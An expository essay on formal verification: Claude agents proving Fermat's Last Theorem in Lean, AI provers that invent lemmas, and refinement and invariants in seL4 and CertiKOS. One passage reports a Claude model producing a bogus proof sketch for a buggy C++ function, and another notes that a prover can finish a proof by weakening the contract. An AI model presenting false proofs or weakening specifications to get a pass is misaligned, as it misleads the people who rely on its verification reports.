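Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents started from one line of Lean, written by people, and invented and proved the other statements in eleven days in August 2026. The agents worked on a shared platform, Prove2Me, where each card holds one theorem statement and, once an agent finds it, a proof. A proof can use the statements of other cards, called its children, before anyone has proved them. The platform checks each proof against only the children's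 statements, much as Dafny checks a call against the called procedure's contract. This let the agents finish the upper parts of the argument while the lower parts were still open. When an agent proved the last open card, at ten in the evening on 17 August, every card above it closed within seconds, including the final theorem.

Since the agents wrote the cards themselves, some cards were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several errors early, though not all. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it, and another agent found a counterexample by doing the computation. That evening, an agent withdrew its approval of a second lemma because the lemma did not require maps between geometric objects with a group operation to respect that operation. Like a wrong invariant,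 a false card only wastes work, because no agent could complete a proof of it. On the ninth day, agents corrected a false statement and proved the whole branch above it within three hours of finding the error.

The agents also kept changing which statements they used. Anthropic tracked the number of proved cards on which the final theorem depended. This number fell on the seventh day because the agents had rearranged the dependency tree, leaving out some cards they had already proved. On the tenth day, an agent dropped a statement about modular curves because it needed analysis that nobody had yet formalized, and instead used an algebraic statement that could build on existing cards. By the end, the platform held about 30,300 proved cards, roughly 800 more than the final theorem uses.

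The agents took the main line of the argument from the 1990s proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, as later mathematicians had set it out, so they knew from the start which big theorems they would need. They restated even these to suit the proof. The cards for the theorems of Mazur and Ribet cover only the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires and, according to the project's documentation, should not be cited as the general theorems. The count of 533,000 supporting lemmas exaggerates the number of distinct ideas. By Claude's own estimate, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

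Comparing two proofs of the same theorem is a better test of how far the theorem determines its lemmas. This is now possible for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude released a Lean proof on 20 November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. A rewritten version that proves the same five main theorems appeared five days later, and its most compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. Michael Rubinstein, who had already checked the original, also confirmed the compact edition in checks that ran it through six kernels.

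*Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares the statements in a lightly tidied copy of the long original proof with those in a more readable edition of the shorter rewrite, which has about 479,000 lines. The tidied copy has 871,784 declarations, meaning named theorems, lemmas and definitions, and the rewrite has 26,018. Only 47 of the rewrite's declarations match one in the original by both name and statement. Nine of those are the five main theorems and the four definitions they use, which the rewrite had to keep. Even among the 5,507 declarations that at least 100 other files of the original use, only 17 survived.

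The long proof used nearly all of its statements. Takamatsu and colleagues traced what the five main theorems depend on, directly or indirectly, and found that this includes 94.8% of the declarations. Deleting the rest would shorten the proof by only 2.8%. The rewrite is short because it has far fewer statements; the average declaration is between 13 and 14 lines long in both versions. Proving the theorem therefore required almost none of the long proof's lemmas in their original form.

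The comparison is textual, so a lemma that the rewrite states in other words counts as new. The shorter version's authors describe it as a rewriting of Alpöge's proof, so the two may well share many ideas. The wording still matters if lemmas are treated as specifications, because it determines what each part of the proof has to establish and what the other parts may rely on, and at that level the two proofs share almost nothing except the result they prove.

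### Proving a lemma and finding one

The Claude agents had to find their lemmas as well as prove them. Most benchmarks for AI provers on real software test only the proving. A common source is the seL4 kernel, for which verification engineers stated many thousands of lemmas over years of work. The system gets one of these lemmas without its proof and has to write a new proof, so it doesn't have to decide what to prove.

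In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AutoReal, a method built around a 7-billion-parameter model, on 660 seL4 theorems. With up to 256 attempts per theorem, the model proved 341, or 51.67%. They gave it the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem, to test proof writing separately from the search for relevant facts. But those lemmas can supply the hardest part of a proof. For example, a prover given the general statement about itrev only has to set ys to [].

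In the paper's own evaluation on a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 54.29% with the list and 22.86% without it. The lemmas already existed in seL4's library in both cases, so without the list the model only had to work out which ones to use, a much smaller task than inventing them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher success rate, 77.6%, on a different and larger set of seL4 theorems. A small model proposes each proof step, Isabelle carries it out, and other tools discard any state that has a counterexample. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's interface to automatic solvers, tries to finish the proof. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems.

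The system does much worse on long proofs. It proved about 20% of 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than 10 lines, and the theorems it solved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. When He and colleagues examined failed searches, they found that 61% of the steps Isabelle rejected cited a lemma, method or constant that did not exist in that context. Their system repairs such a step by substituting existing lemmas with similar names, but it does not try to state and prove the missing lemma.

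One of the system's successes is close to an experiment in removing lemmas. The theorem is about the code that handles memory faults, and the human proof is a single compound command that cites lemmas prepared for the purpose. The system used none of those lemmas, needed 29 steps, and at four points had to introduce an intermediate postcondition of its own. So a benchmark that supplies the theorem can still require some invention, although the score doesn't show how much.

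Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, made finding lemmas the main task. Their agent, LemmaNet, works on the formulas that Frama-C generates from annotated C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. For example, one program converts hexadecimal text into bytes, reading two characters per loop iteration. One invariant is that the reading position never falls behind its starting point, which is obvious because the position only moves forward. Frama-C turns this into a page of formulas about integer ranges and memory, where an address is a block plus an offset within it. LemmaNet found two lemmas that make the proof short. The first is that moving an address forward within a block keeps it at or after any earlier address. The second is that if one address comes at or before another, both are in the same block.

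LemmaNet finds such lemmas from the program's code. It prompts a language model, GPT-5.2, to write and prove a simple version of the claim, compare it with Frama-C's version, and suggest lemmas that connect the two. The simple version might misrepresent the program, so LemmaNet uses it only as a source of ideas and always proves Frama-C's formula in the end. When a lemma doesn't quite fit, the agent revises it during the proof.

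LemmaNet proved 364 of 941 formulas (39%), compared with 287 for the agent it extends. Without the step in which the model reads the program, the number fell to 301, so most of the gain depended on information about the code's purpose. LemmaNet alone proved 78 formulas, and 69 of those proofs used at least one invented lemma. The older agent proved 25 formulas that LemmaNet missed. In seven of those cases, extra lemmas hindered LemmaNet because it spent too long adapting them when a similar one was already available.

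Most of these inventions are modest. Zhao and colleagues found that in 61 of the 69 proofs, a lemma connected Frama-C's encoding to the program's concepts, as in the example with addresses. They add that the lemmas from the first stage rarely needed substantial proofs. This work is useful but mostly translation. The statement about itrev requires a different kind of insight.

The Dafny experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to that kind. Their system, Prometheus, first splits nested loops into separate procedures with their own contracts, then merges the code again once it has proofs. When Dafny cannot verify an assertion or an invariant, Prometheus prompts a language model for a lemma that would help, then for further lemmas to prove that one, and so on. It verified 19 of 22 programs, compared with 15 for the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, given only Dafny's error messages. On eight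 harder programs, people supplied an outline of each proof in ordinary language, so part of the inventing was already done. Prometheus then solved seven, and the model alone solved two. For one of these programs, the human solution had five lemmas, while Prometheus used 18 on average.

In another test, Wang and colleagues took 13 programs that the model alone had verified and rewrote only their specifications, for example by reversing the direction of a recursive definition, as with the sum that splits at the front or at the end. The model alone then verified only four of the 13, and Prometheus verified nine. In three of its four failures, Prometheus had proposed lemmas to connect the specification to the code but could not prove them. The sample is small and the model is old, and the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could find and prove lemmas on a far larger scale. But the drop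 was caused by the wording of the specifications, so people who write a top-level specification also decide, usually without knowing it, which lemmas the prover will have to invent.

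## Refinement layers and the invariants that connect them

The top-level specification of a system that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system, is often a kind of program, like the slow Fibonacci function in Dafny's guide. It is a simplified model of the whole system, with its own state and steps. The prover has to show, directly or through refinement layers, that the model allows everything an outside observer could see the code do.

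### Matching single steps

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2022) explains refinement with a system that receives integers one at a time and outputs the average of all integers so far after each one. The abstract model stores only the count and sum of the integers it has averaged. The detailed model stores the full list. After receiving 3 and then −2, both have output 3 and then 1/2, but the abstract model holds a count of 2 and a sum of 1, while the detailed model holds the list [3, −2].

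Forward simulation reduces the comparison of whole runs, which can have any length, to single steps. The prover chooses a relation R between the states a of the abstract model and the states c of the detailed one, and proves three conditions, in which an arrow stands for one step on the same input:

```
start:  every initial c has an initial a with R(a, c)
step:   if R(a, c) and c → c', then some a' has a → a' and R(a', c')
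view:   if R(a, c), then a and c look the same from outside
```

Every run of the detailed program starts in a state that the relation R links to some abstract starting state. Each step has a matching abstract step after which R holds again, so by induction the whole run has an abstract counterpart with the same externally visible behavior. R works like a loop invariant, except that it describes two programs running side by side.

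For the averaging system, R might require the count to equal the length of the list and the sum to equal the total of its entries. This holds while the system waits for input but fails just after an integer arrives, because the detailed model adds the integer to its list at once, while the abstract model counts it only when producing the output. R therefore has to exclude the last entry of the list while an output is pending.

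Even this R is not enough. Suppose 5 has just arrived but the list is [3, 7]. R links this state to an abstract state with a count of 1 and a sum of 3. The detailed model outputs 5, the average of 3 and 7, while the abstract model outputs 4, the average of 3 and 5. The step condition fails, although no run reaches this state. The prover has to exclude the state with an invariant of the detailed model, namely that a pending integer is always the last entry of the list.

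Cock, Klein and Sewell, in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, build such invariants into their definition of forward simulation, which they developed for the seL4 kernel. Their formal statement that detailed code corresponds to abstract code has a precondition for each side, and the prover may assume both. If both pieces of code consist of two parts in sequence, the prover can match the first parts and the second parts separately, as long as the first parts establish the preconditions of the second. Up to four people could therefore work on the proof at once without much conflict.

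The code and the top-level specification fix only the bottom and top layers of such a proof. The prover has to design R, the invariants and any models in between.

### From the abstract kernel to C

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel cut down to a few basic services: threads, separate memory spaces for programs, messages between them, and control over who may use what. Programs hold capabilities, which are tokens that permit certain operations on one object, such as a thread or a region of memory. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, by way of a middle layer called the executable specification.

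| Layer | Original source | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | about 75 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 | about 80 |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 | 0 |

The abstract specification describes the effect of every system call, down to the binary format of its arguments, but represents the kernel's data as sets, lists, trees and functions. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms of the real kernel, but leaves out how C lays out the data in memory.

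The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, illustrates the difference. The abstract specification describes it in a few lines. The scheduler forms the set of all runnable threads and either picks any of them or switches to the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it keeps a queue of threads for each priority. It searches the queues from highest priority to lowest, removes any thread it finds that cannot run, and switches to the first one that can, or to the idle thread if there is none. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

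For refinement, the prover has to show that the abstract scheduler could have chosen the same thread as the search. The abstract state has no queues, only threads that each record whether they can run. The kernel's queues duplicate part of this information to make finding a runnable thread fast, so the prover needs an invariant that the queues and the thread states agree.

Any code that changes a thread's state or priority could break this agreement. When the C function for setting a priority handles a runnable thread that is already in a queue, it removes the thread from the old queue, adds it to the new one, and only then writes the new priority into the thread's record. For a moment the thread is in the queue for its new priority while its record still shows the old one. The kernel has to restore the invariant before it runs any code that relies on it, which is one reason seL4 handles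 interrupts only at a few chosen points.

The abstract scheduler is deliberately loose. In the version Klein and colleagues print, it may always choose the idle thread, so a kernel that never ran anything else would satisfy this part of the specification, just as a procedure that always returns 0 satisfies the first contract for the absolute value. The refinement theorem doesn't guarantee that high-priority threads run first. That rule appears only in the executable specification and the layers below it.

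The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The middle layer doesn't appear in this final theorem, much as a lemma doesn't appear in the statement of the theorem it helps to prove.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the executable specification was written first, not added because a proof had got stuck. The abstract specification came second and the C code last. The designers had written a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, which they could run on simulated hardware, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The people who wrote the abstract specification therefore already had a design to work from. The same paper describes a later extension of the chain below C, in which automatic tools prove that the compiled machine code refines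 the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

### Why the kernel may delete an object

Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and sort them into four categories:

- Low-level memory invariants: no object lies at address 0, objects do not overlap, and each is aligned to its size.
- Typing invariants: every reference that the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.
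- Data structure invariants: for example, the forward and backward links of a list match, and other lists end where they should.
- Algorithmic invariants, which are specific to seL4: for example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply.

A type-safe programming language would guarantee some of the memory and typing invariants. The algorithmic invariants were the most complex and took most of the proof effort. Many of them exist to support the typing invariants, which Cock and colleagues describe as the main reason for almost all the others. Most kernel code preserves object types in an obvious way. The hard cases are removing an object and reusing its memory for another type, because any leftover reference would then point to an object of the wrong type.

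An untyped capability gives its holder a region of free memory, which the holder can divide into smaller regions or turn into kernel objects. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which. Before it reuses a region, it has to be sure that nothing anywhere still refers to an object there. Instead of searching memory, it only checks whether the untyped capability has any children in the tree, which takes a simple pointer comparison. Three invariants justify this shortcut:

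- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere in memory.
- If an untyped capability covers part of another capability's region, it is a descendant of that other capability.
- If a capability points to an object whose memory an untyped capability covers, it is a descendant of the untyped capability.

If the untyped capability has no children, no capability points to an object in its region, and no smaller untyped capability covers part of it. The objects there also contain no references, since otherwise a capability to them would exist. The next step uses a symmetry invariant: if object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects. No other object therefore refers to the objects in the region, so the kernel can safely reuse their memory. The prover must still show that the deletion preserves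 every invariant used in this argument.

The abstract specification includes the capability tree but doesn't state these facts about it. They follow from how all the system calls together handle the tree. About half of the 150 invariants likewise describe the top-level specification itself. At 4,900 lines, this model is large enough to need its own intermediate specifications before anyone can prove much about it.

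The kernel's programmers usually knew the invariants already. According to Cock and colleagues, the programmers relied on them to omit unnecessary checks and could often explain clearly why a property should hold, but nobody had asked them to until the proof required it. The verification team started from the typing invariant and added others as the proof demanded them. Several times they tried a simple formulation and found, several thousand lines of proof later, that one operation needed the complicated one. In hindsight, they would have started with the strongest invariant they thought they could prove. A very weak invariant was enough for the small loop with x and y, but a kernel invariant must hold across many more operations, any of which may need what a weak one leaves out.

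### What the invariants cost

Klein and colleagues report that the abstract specification took about 4 person-months to write, and that proving that the executable specification refines it took 8 person-years. Invariants took up 80% of the proof effort, and comparing the two models took up the other 20%. The team therefore spent about 6.4 person-years, or 77 person-months, on invariants, about 19 times as long as they spent first writing the abstract specification.

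The 4 months in this ratio exclude the several hundred changes that the team later made to the specification, as well as the design work on which it rested. The Haskell prototype took about 2 person-years and the translator to Isabelle another 3 months. If both count as specification work, the ratio drops from 19 to about 2.5. The 6.4 years exclude most of the 9 person-years that went into tools and libraries, which would raise the ratio if counted.

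The 6.4 years cover both finding the invariants and proving them, and Klein and colleagues do not separate the two. This matters for the proposal that people specify and machines prove, because an AI prover that only wrote proofs for invariants supplied by people might save most of this time or little of it. The figure does show that comparing the specification with the code, which is what the final theorem is about, was the smaller part of the work.

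In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix. In 5 person-years, it finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. The team also concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the effort.

The second refinement, from the executable specification to C, took less than 3 person-years. The team proved no invariants about the C code because it could use those already proved for the executable specification, with a few additions to justify optimizations in C. The middle layer saved work because the team could make the difficult arguments about queues and capabilities without also reasoning about C's memory model.

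Invariants also determine how much work later changes take. Klein and colleagues took a day to design and build a system call that performs a fixed series of existing calls, and less than a week to verify it. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%, and re-verification took one and a half to two person-years. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code brought many new ones, and every operation in the kernel had to preserve them.

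Adding reply capabilities took more proof work for its size than any other change. The kernel creates a reply capability when a program receives a message, so that the program can answer once, and deletes it immediately after use. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions, and the proof depended on those conditions. The team now had to establish them on many new paths through the code. Where a condition turned out to be false, the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and each changed invariant had to be proved again for the whole kernel.

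Cock and colleagues suspect that the total effort grows with the square of the kernel's size. If a kernel has twice as many features, it needs about twice as many invariants, and twice as many operations have to preserve each of them. They expect the effort of comparing the two models to grow only in proportion to the size of the code.

In their later paper, Klein and colleagues did find a quadratic pattern, but for individual lemmas. Across six proof projects, four of them from seL4, the length of a lemma's proof in lines grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions behind its statement. In most cases the pattern is much weaker unless one ignores definitions that the proof never uses. In a wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments, the pattern held for only about 50, and software verification was the most common subject among those. This supports the idea that proof effort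 rises quickly as statements get more complicated, but it doesn't test the guess about whole kernels.

### Thirty-seven layers

If most of the effort goes into connections between parts, dividing the system into more layers may help. CertiKOS, a framework from Yale University, treats a kernel as a stack of thin layers, each of which offers some operations to the layer above and hides what lies beneath. Gu, Koenig and colleagues verified several kernels this way in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (2015). The most realistic has 37 layers for about 3,000 lines of C and assembly code, and can run Linux as a guest.

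Thread queues show why a prover would add a layer. In the C code, a queue is a chain of thread records with pointers in both directions. Code that uses the queue depends only on it behaving like a list, where removing the first thread leaves the rest. Without the extra layer, a proof would have to deal with C's memory and the change from pointers to lists at the same time.

Gu and colleagues insert a model between the C code for a thread queue and the description of the queue as a list. The model has the same records and links as the C code, but uses mathematical tables instead of arrays and numbers instead of pointers. Its function for removing a thread follows the C function case by case, so it is easy to prove that the C code implements it. The proof that the model behaves like a list then involves no C. The model exists only to make the proof manageable, and neither the queue's programmer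 nor its users need it.

A layer's specification has to describe everything about it that could affect the programs above it, so that any two implementations of the layer are interchangeable. Gu and colleagues call this a deep specification. The absolute value contract that also allows 0 as a result is not deep, and neither is seL4's abstract scheduler. A deep specification has to support proofs about programs that nobody has written yet, so it must be more complete than a loop invariant, which may omit whatever its one proof doesn't need.

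Code in higher layers cannot break the invariants of lower ones, because it can reach their hidden data only through operations that preserve those invariants. Layering also simplifies starting the kernel. Without it, each function's specification would have to include whether every module it depends on had already started, which could make the specifications and proofs grow quadratically.

The base CertiKOS kernel took 9.5 person-months to plan and develop, plus 2 to link the parts into a running system. Adding support for virtual machines then took nine new layers and 1.5 person-months. Reply capabilities took a person-year in seL4, but comparing the two efforts directly is unfair to seL4. The CertiKOS kernel is about a third of its size, and virtual machines are a fairly separate feature, whereas reply capabilities affected assumptions throughout seL4.

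*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019) extends CertiKOS to mC2, a 6,500-line kernel that runs on several processors at once. People have to trust the 450-line top-level specification of the system calls and the 943-line model of the hardware. The proof needed another 5,249 lines of specification for the functions inside the kernel, nearly 12 times as many as for the system calls.

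There are also about 40,000 lines of auxiliary definitions, lemmas, theorems and invariants. These invented statements and definitions take up almost as much space as the proof scripts for the new concurrency features, which have 50,000 lines. Lines are a crude measure, and many of the lemmas are probably routine, but if all these statements count as specifications, a person who had written the 450 lines would have written only about 1% of the kernel's formal specifications.

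Some of mC2's invariants are about code outside the layer that the prover is working on. In one of its locks, a processor takes the next numbered ticket and waits until the lock reaches that number. The layer above treats acquiring the lock as a single step that always succeeds. Only one processor can hold the lock at a time because no two waiting processors have the same number. The waiting processors' numbers remain distinct even when the numbers overflow and restart from 0, as long as there are fewer than 2^32 processors.

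The lock's code cannot guarantee that the waiting ends, since another processor might never release the lock. The prover therefore assumes, as an invariant about the other processors, that whichever one holds the lock releases it within m steps. If the hardware also gives every processor a turn within n steps, the waiting loop ends after at most n × m × the number of processors rounds. The prover then shows that the code on each processor satisfies the invariant that the other processors' proofs assumed. These assumptions are contracts between processors, and neither the system call specification nor the lock's code contains them.

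### Variables that the program does not have

Refinement proofs sometimes need ghost variables too, like the record of past votes in the Raft proof. A program for the averaging system that stores only the count and the sum gives the same outputs as one that stores the list, so it refines a specification that uses the list. But the count and sum don't determine the list, since [3, −2] and [0, 1] both have a count of 2 and a sum of 1.

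This is a problem for refinement mappings, a common and stricter form of R in which each detailed state determines a single abstract state. The usual remedy is a history variable, a ghost variable that records past events. In the averaging example, it records every input, and the prover maps the record to the specification's list. The prover could also avoid the variable here by using forward simulation, whose looser R can link a count and a sum to every list with that count and sum.

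Remembering the past does not always help, even with the looser R. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values, one after another. The specification chooses all ten values before it displays the first, while the program chooses each value only when it displays it. An observer cannot tell the systems apart, so the program refines the specification, but no forward simulation can prove it. When the first value appears, the specification has already fixed the other nine, and the program may still choose differently. So for any R, some later step of the program will have no matching step in the specification.

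The prover can solve this with a prophecy variable, which holds a guess about the future. Here the program starts with a guess at all ten values and may then display only what it guessed. Since it may start with any guess, it can still produce every sequence it could before, and the guess adds no new ones. R can now set the specification's ten values equal to the guess. In a note published with the abstract of Abadi and Lamport's paper, Lamport recalls that a colleague, Jim Saxe, found a simple example that history variables could not handle and devised a more complicated rule for it. Lamport introduced prophecy variables to make that rule unnecessary.

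The program may also take too few steps to match the specification. Suppose each describes a clock that displays hours and minutes. The specification counts hidden seconds one at a time, while the program advances ten seconds at a time, so the display changes every 60 steps in the specification but every 6 in the program. The prover can add idle steps to the program, which change nothing an observer can see, until both take the same number of steps between display changes.

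Abadi and Lamport proved that such additions are enough under fairly general conditions. If a program refines a specification, the prover can add history and prophecy variables to the program, including ones that insert idle steps, so that a refinement mapping exists. The theorem, which also appeared in a 1991 journal version, has three hypotheses:

- The program's requirements about what must eventually happen do not forbid any finite series of steps that its ordinary rules allow.
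- After any finite number of visible steps, the specification leaves only finitely many possibilities for its hidden state.
- If the specification forbids a complete run, the visible part of the run and some finite portion of the whole are enough to show this.

Like Cook's theorem about loop invariants, this result guarantees that the right addition exists but does not make it easy to find. Lamport and Merz admit that the original prophecy variables were hard to define even for simple examples, and that they never managed to define them for realistic ones, because reasoning backwards from the future is difficult.

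Lamport and Merz's replacement variable predicts which of several possible actions will come next. In one example, the averaging system may process an integer or discard it, and only the outputs are visible. The new variable predicts which will happen, and the refinement mapping makes the abstract system ignore any integer that the program is going to discard. Lamport and Merz prove a completeness theorem for these variables without the three hypotheses. They find the new variables much easier to use, and sketch how they would help prove linearizability, the property that Raft's clients rely on. The prover still has to decide which actions to predict and when to make each prediction.

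## How failed proofs change the top-level specification

In most of the examples so far, the top-level specification stayed fixed while the prover invented statements to prove that the program met it. If the program does not satisfy the specification, no invariant, lemma or refinement layer can make the proof succeed, and someone has to change the code or the specification.

### Why a proof gets stuck

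*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) lists seven reasons why a prover may fail. Three are bugs in the tools: in the prover, in its solver, or in the formal definition of the programming language. The other four can occur even with perfect tools:

- the code is wrong;
- a statement invented for the proof, such as a lemma or an invariant, is wrong;
- the top-level specification is wrong;
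- all of these are right, but the prover has not searched enough or is too weak to find the proof.

A proof can fail because an invariant or lemma is missing, or because the code contradicts the specification. The best evidence for telling these cases apart is a counterexample, a run that starts in a state the precondition allows and ends in one that violates the postcondition. No added invariant or lemma can resolve that contradiction. The run does not show whether the code or the specification is wrong.

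A failed preservation step is weaker evidence against a candidate invariant. If the program can never reach the state in which the step fails, like the one with s = −8 in the summing loop, the invariant only needs strengthening. If the program can reach that state, the invariant is false and the prover has to replace it.

*Your Proof Fails?* (2015) automates part of this diagnosis for C programs by turning the annotations into executable code and generating tests. The tool first looks for inputs on which a function violates its own contract. If it finds none, it looks for a weakness in the contracts the proof relies on, such as those of called functions. The absolute value contract that also allows 0 has such a weakness. If neither search finds anything, the prover is probably too weak, though finitely many tests cannot establish this.

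A proof checker cannot diagnose why a proof attempt failed. It checks finished proofs, and another attempt might still succeed after it rejects one. A prover can turn a counterexample into a checked proof that the program violates the specification, but the checker cannot determine whether people would rather keep the program or the specification. Retrying never succeeds if the statement is false, which is a gap in Kleppmann's argument that the model can simply try again whenever the checker rejects its proof.

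Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain in Rocq, reports that Codex and Claude agents often spend days trying to prove a false property, yet find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. In June 2026, the company tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a C++ function with a known bug. The model repeatedly missed the bug when it had only the code and a design document. When it was given the function's formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus proof. It found the bug when asked for a counterexample in the same conversation. The specification was right and the code was wrong, but the request for a proof sketch had implied that both were right.

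### One overflow and three contracts

The summing loop used unbounded integers. Suppose s and the array entries are instead 8-bit unsigned integers, which range from 0 to 255, while i and n stay unbounded. When a sum exceeds 255, the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 256. For the array [200, 100], the loop returns 44, although the contract requires 300.

The proof fails at the preservation step, in the state with i = 1 and s = 200. The invariant holds there because the first entry is 200. After the next round, s is 44, but the first two entries sum to 300. The program reaches both states from a permitted start and then returns the wrong answer, so looking for a better invariant is pointless. At least three repairs would produce a program that a verifier accepts.

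| Repair | New contract | Entries 200 and 100 | Change to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the input | callers must ensure that the sum is at most 255 | call not allowed | none |
| Widen the result | s has 16 bits, and the array has at most 257 entries | 300 | s gets a larger type |
| Promise less | the result is the sum modulo 256 | 44 | none |

Restricting the input keeps the old invariant valid, but the proof now needs a lemma that the sum of the first i + 1 entries never exceeds the sum of all entries. This is true because unsigned entries cannot be negative. Callers also have to know that the sum is small before they call the procedure that computes it. That may be easy for the ages of two children, but it may be impossible when the entries come from a network.

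Widening the result gives the answer most people would expect, but any fixed width still limits n, and the contract has to state that limit. The largest 16-bit number is 65,535, which is 257 times 255, so the loop is safe for up to 257 entries. With 32 bits, it is safe for up to 16,843,009. Unbounded integers would avoid the limit but use more time and memory.

With the weaker promise, the invariant becomes "s is the sum of the first i entries modulo 256". Every round preserves it, whatever the entries are. This repair changes neither the code nor the precondition. The resulting theorem is right for a simple checksum, which detects accidental changes in a file, but almost worthless for adding up amounts of money.

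The three repaired programs are different products, and the failed proof gives no reason to prefer one of them. Whether the original specification or the code was wrong depends on what people want the program for. If the loop is meant to compute a checksum, the specification was wrong, but if it is meant to total an account, the code was. A prover that only has to finish the proof can do so most easily by restricting the input or promising less, since neither requires changing the loop. The one-gibibyte limit in the zlib theorem is an input restriction.

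### What the seL4 proofs changed

Klein and colleagues report that proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. The changes to the abstract specification amount to about one for every 16 lines.

About half of the 500 changes corrected bugs in the algorithms or the design. Many of the algorithmic bugs were missing checks on user input, or side effects that broke a global invariant in the middle of an operation. Others were overly strong assumptions about the running kernel. Surprisingly many bugs were simple typos, even though the team had already tested the executable specification fairly well.

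The team made the other half of the changes to make the proof easier. The verifiers could rearrange the kernel's design after asking the designers how a change would affect performance. Klein and colleagues consider this essential to finishing in the time available. They don't report how many of the 300 changes altered behaviour that users could observe. Rewriting a definition in an equivalent form also counts as a change, so what the specification guarantees users probably changed far fewer than 300 times.

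The team next verified the C code, in which student projects and a port to another processor had already uncovered 16 defects. The verification found another 144 and led to 54 further code changes made only to help the proof. None of the bugs were deep, because the programmers had written the C code from a detailed specification that the team had already verified. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for NULL instead.

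Even at this stage, the abstract and executable specifications changed another 78 times. Of these changes, 44 made the proof easier. The other 34 added restrictions of the implementation, such as the maximum size of the identifiers for virtual address spaces, because Klein and colleagues thought users should be able to see them in the specification. Like the limit of 257 entries, these restrictions may be reasonable in the code, but a specification that omits them describes behavior the code doesn't provide.

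### Secrets and loose specifications

A specification that has already supported one complete proof may have to change again when people want to prove another property of the system, as happened with confidentiality in seL4.

Refinement preserves every property that a contract can express. If no run of the abstract model ends in a bad state, no run of the code does either. Confidentiality is harder because it compares runs. If two runs differ only in a secret, an observer who isn't allowed to know the secret should see the same thing in both. A specification that leaves choices open can appear to guarantee this while a program that refines it does not:

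```
specification:  output 0 or 1 (either is allowed)
program:        output the secret bit

possible outputs      secret = 0     secret = 1
specification         {0, 1}         {0, 1}
program               {0}            {1}
```

The specification allows the same outputs for both secrets, so the output seems to reveal nothing. The program refines the specification because it produces only outputs that the specification allows. But anyone who sees the program's output can tell which secret it holds. seL4's abstract scheduler also leaves the choice of thread open, so a kernel that picked threads according to a secret would still refine it.

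Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, proved confidentiality for the kernel's C code. They divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and a policy determines which partitions may send information to which others. Slightly simplified, their definition of confidentiality for a partition p is:

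```
if    s and t are states the system can reach, and they agree on
      the scheduler's data, on p, and on every partition that
      may influence p during the next n steps
then  every state n steps after s agrees on p with
      every state n steps after t
```

The loose specification above fails this test even if s and t are the same state, because one run may output 0 and another 1. The definition is strict so that refinement preserves the property. Every run of a program that refines a specification is also a run of the specification, so if all pairs of runs agree in the specification, all pairs agree in the program. The specification therefore can't leave open any choice whose result users can see.

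In several places, the seL4 kernel used data from its C memory to make a choice that programs could observe. The abstract specification did not contain this data, so it left the choice open. Murray and colleagues added enough detail to the specification to determine these choices. They then had to re-establish both the refinement proof and an earlier proof that programs can change only what their capabilities permit. They left some other choices open, such as how the kernel assigns the hardware's identifiers for address spaces, because the kernel never reveals the results to programs.

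The whole project took about 51 person-months, of which 23 went to making the specification more deterministic and 26 to the confidentiality proof itself. Murray and colleagues still consider the effort worthwhile, since they estimate that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

Murray and colleagues hardly changed the C code, making only one small simplification and adding a scheduler that gives each partition a fixed-length turn in a fixed order. They dealt with two other leaks by adding assumptions to the theorem, much like the restriction on the sum.

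One leak came from the kernel deleting an object when the last capability to it disappears. A program that deletes its own capability may therefore be able to tell whether another partition still has one. This possibility surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The theorem now assumes that whoever sets up the system stores an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, in a place no partition can reach, so that no partition can delete the last copy. The other leak came from interrupts, which the kernel does not keep separate between partitions. The theorem assumes that all interrupts except the timer's are switched off.

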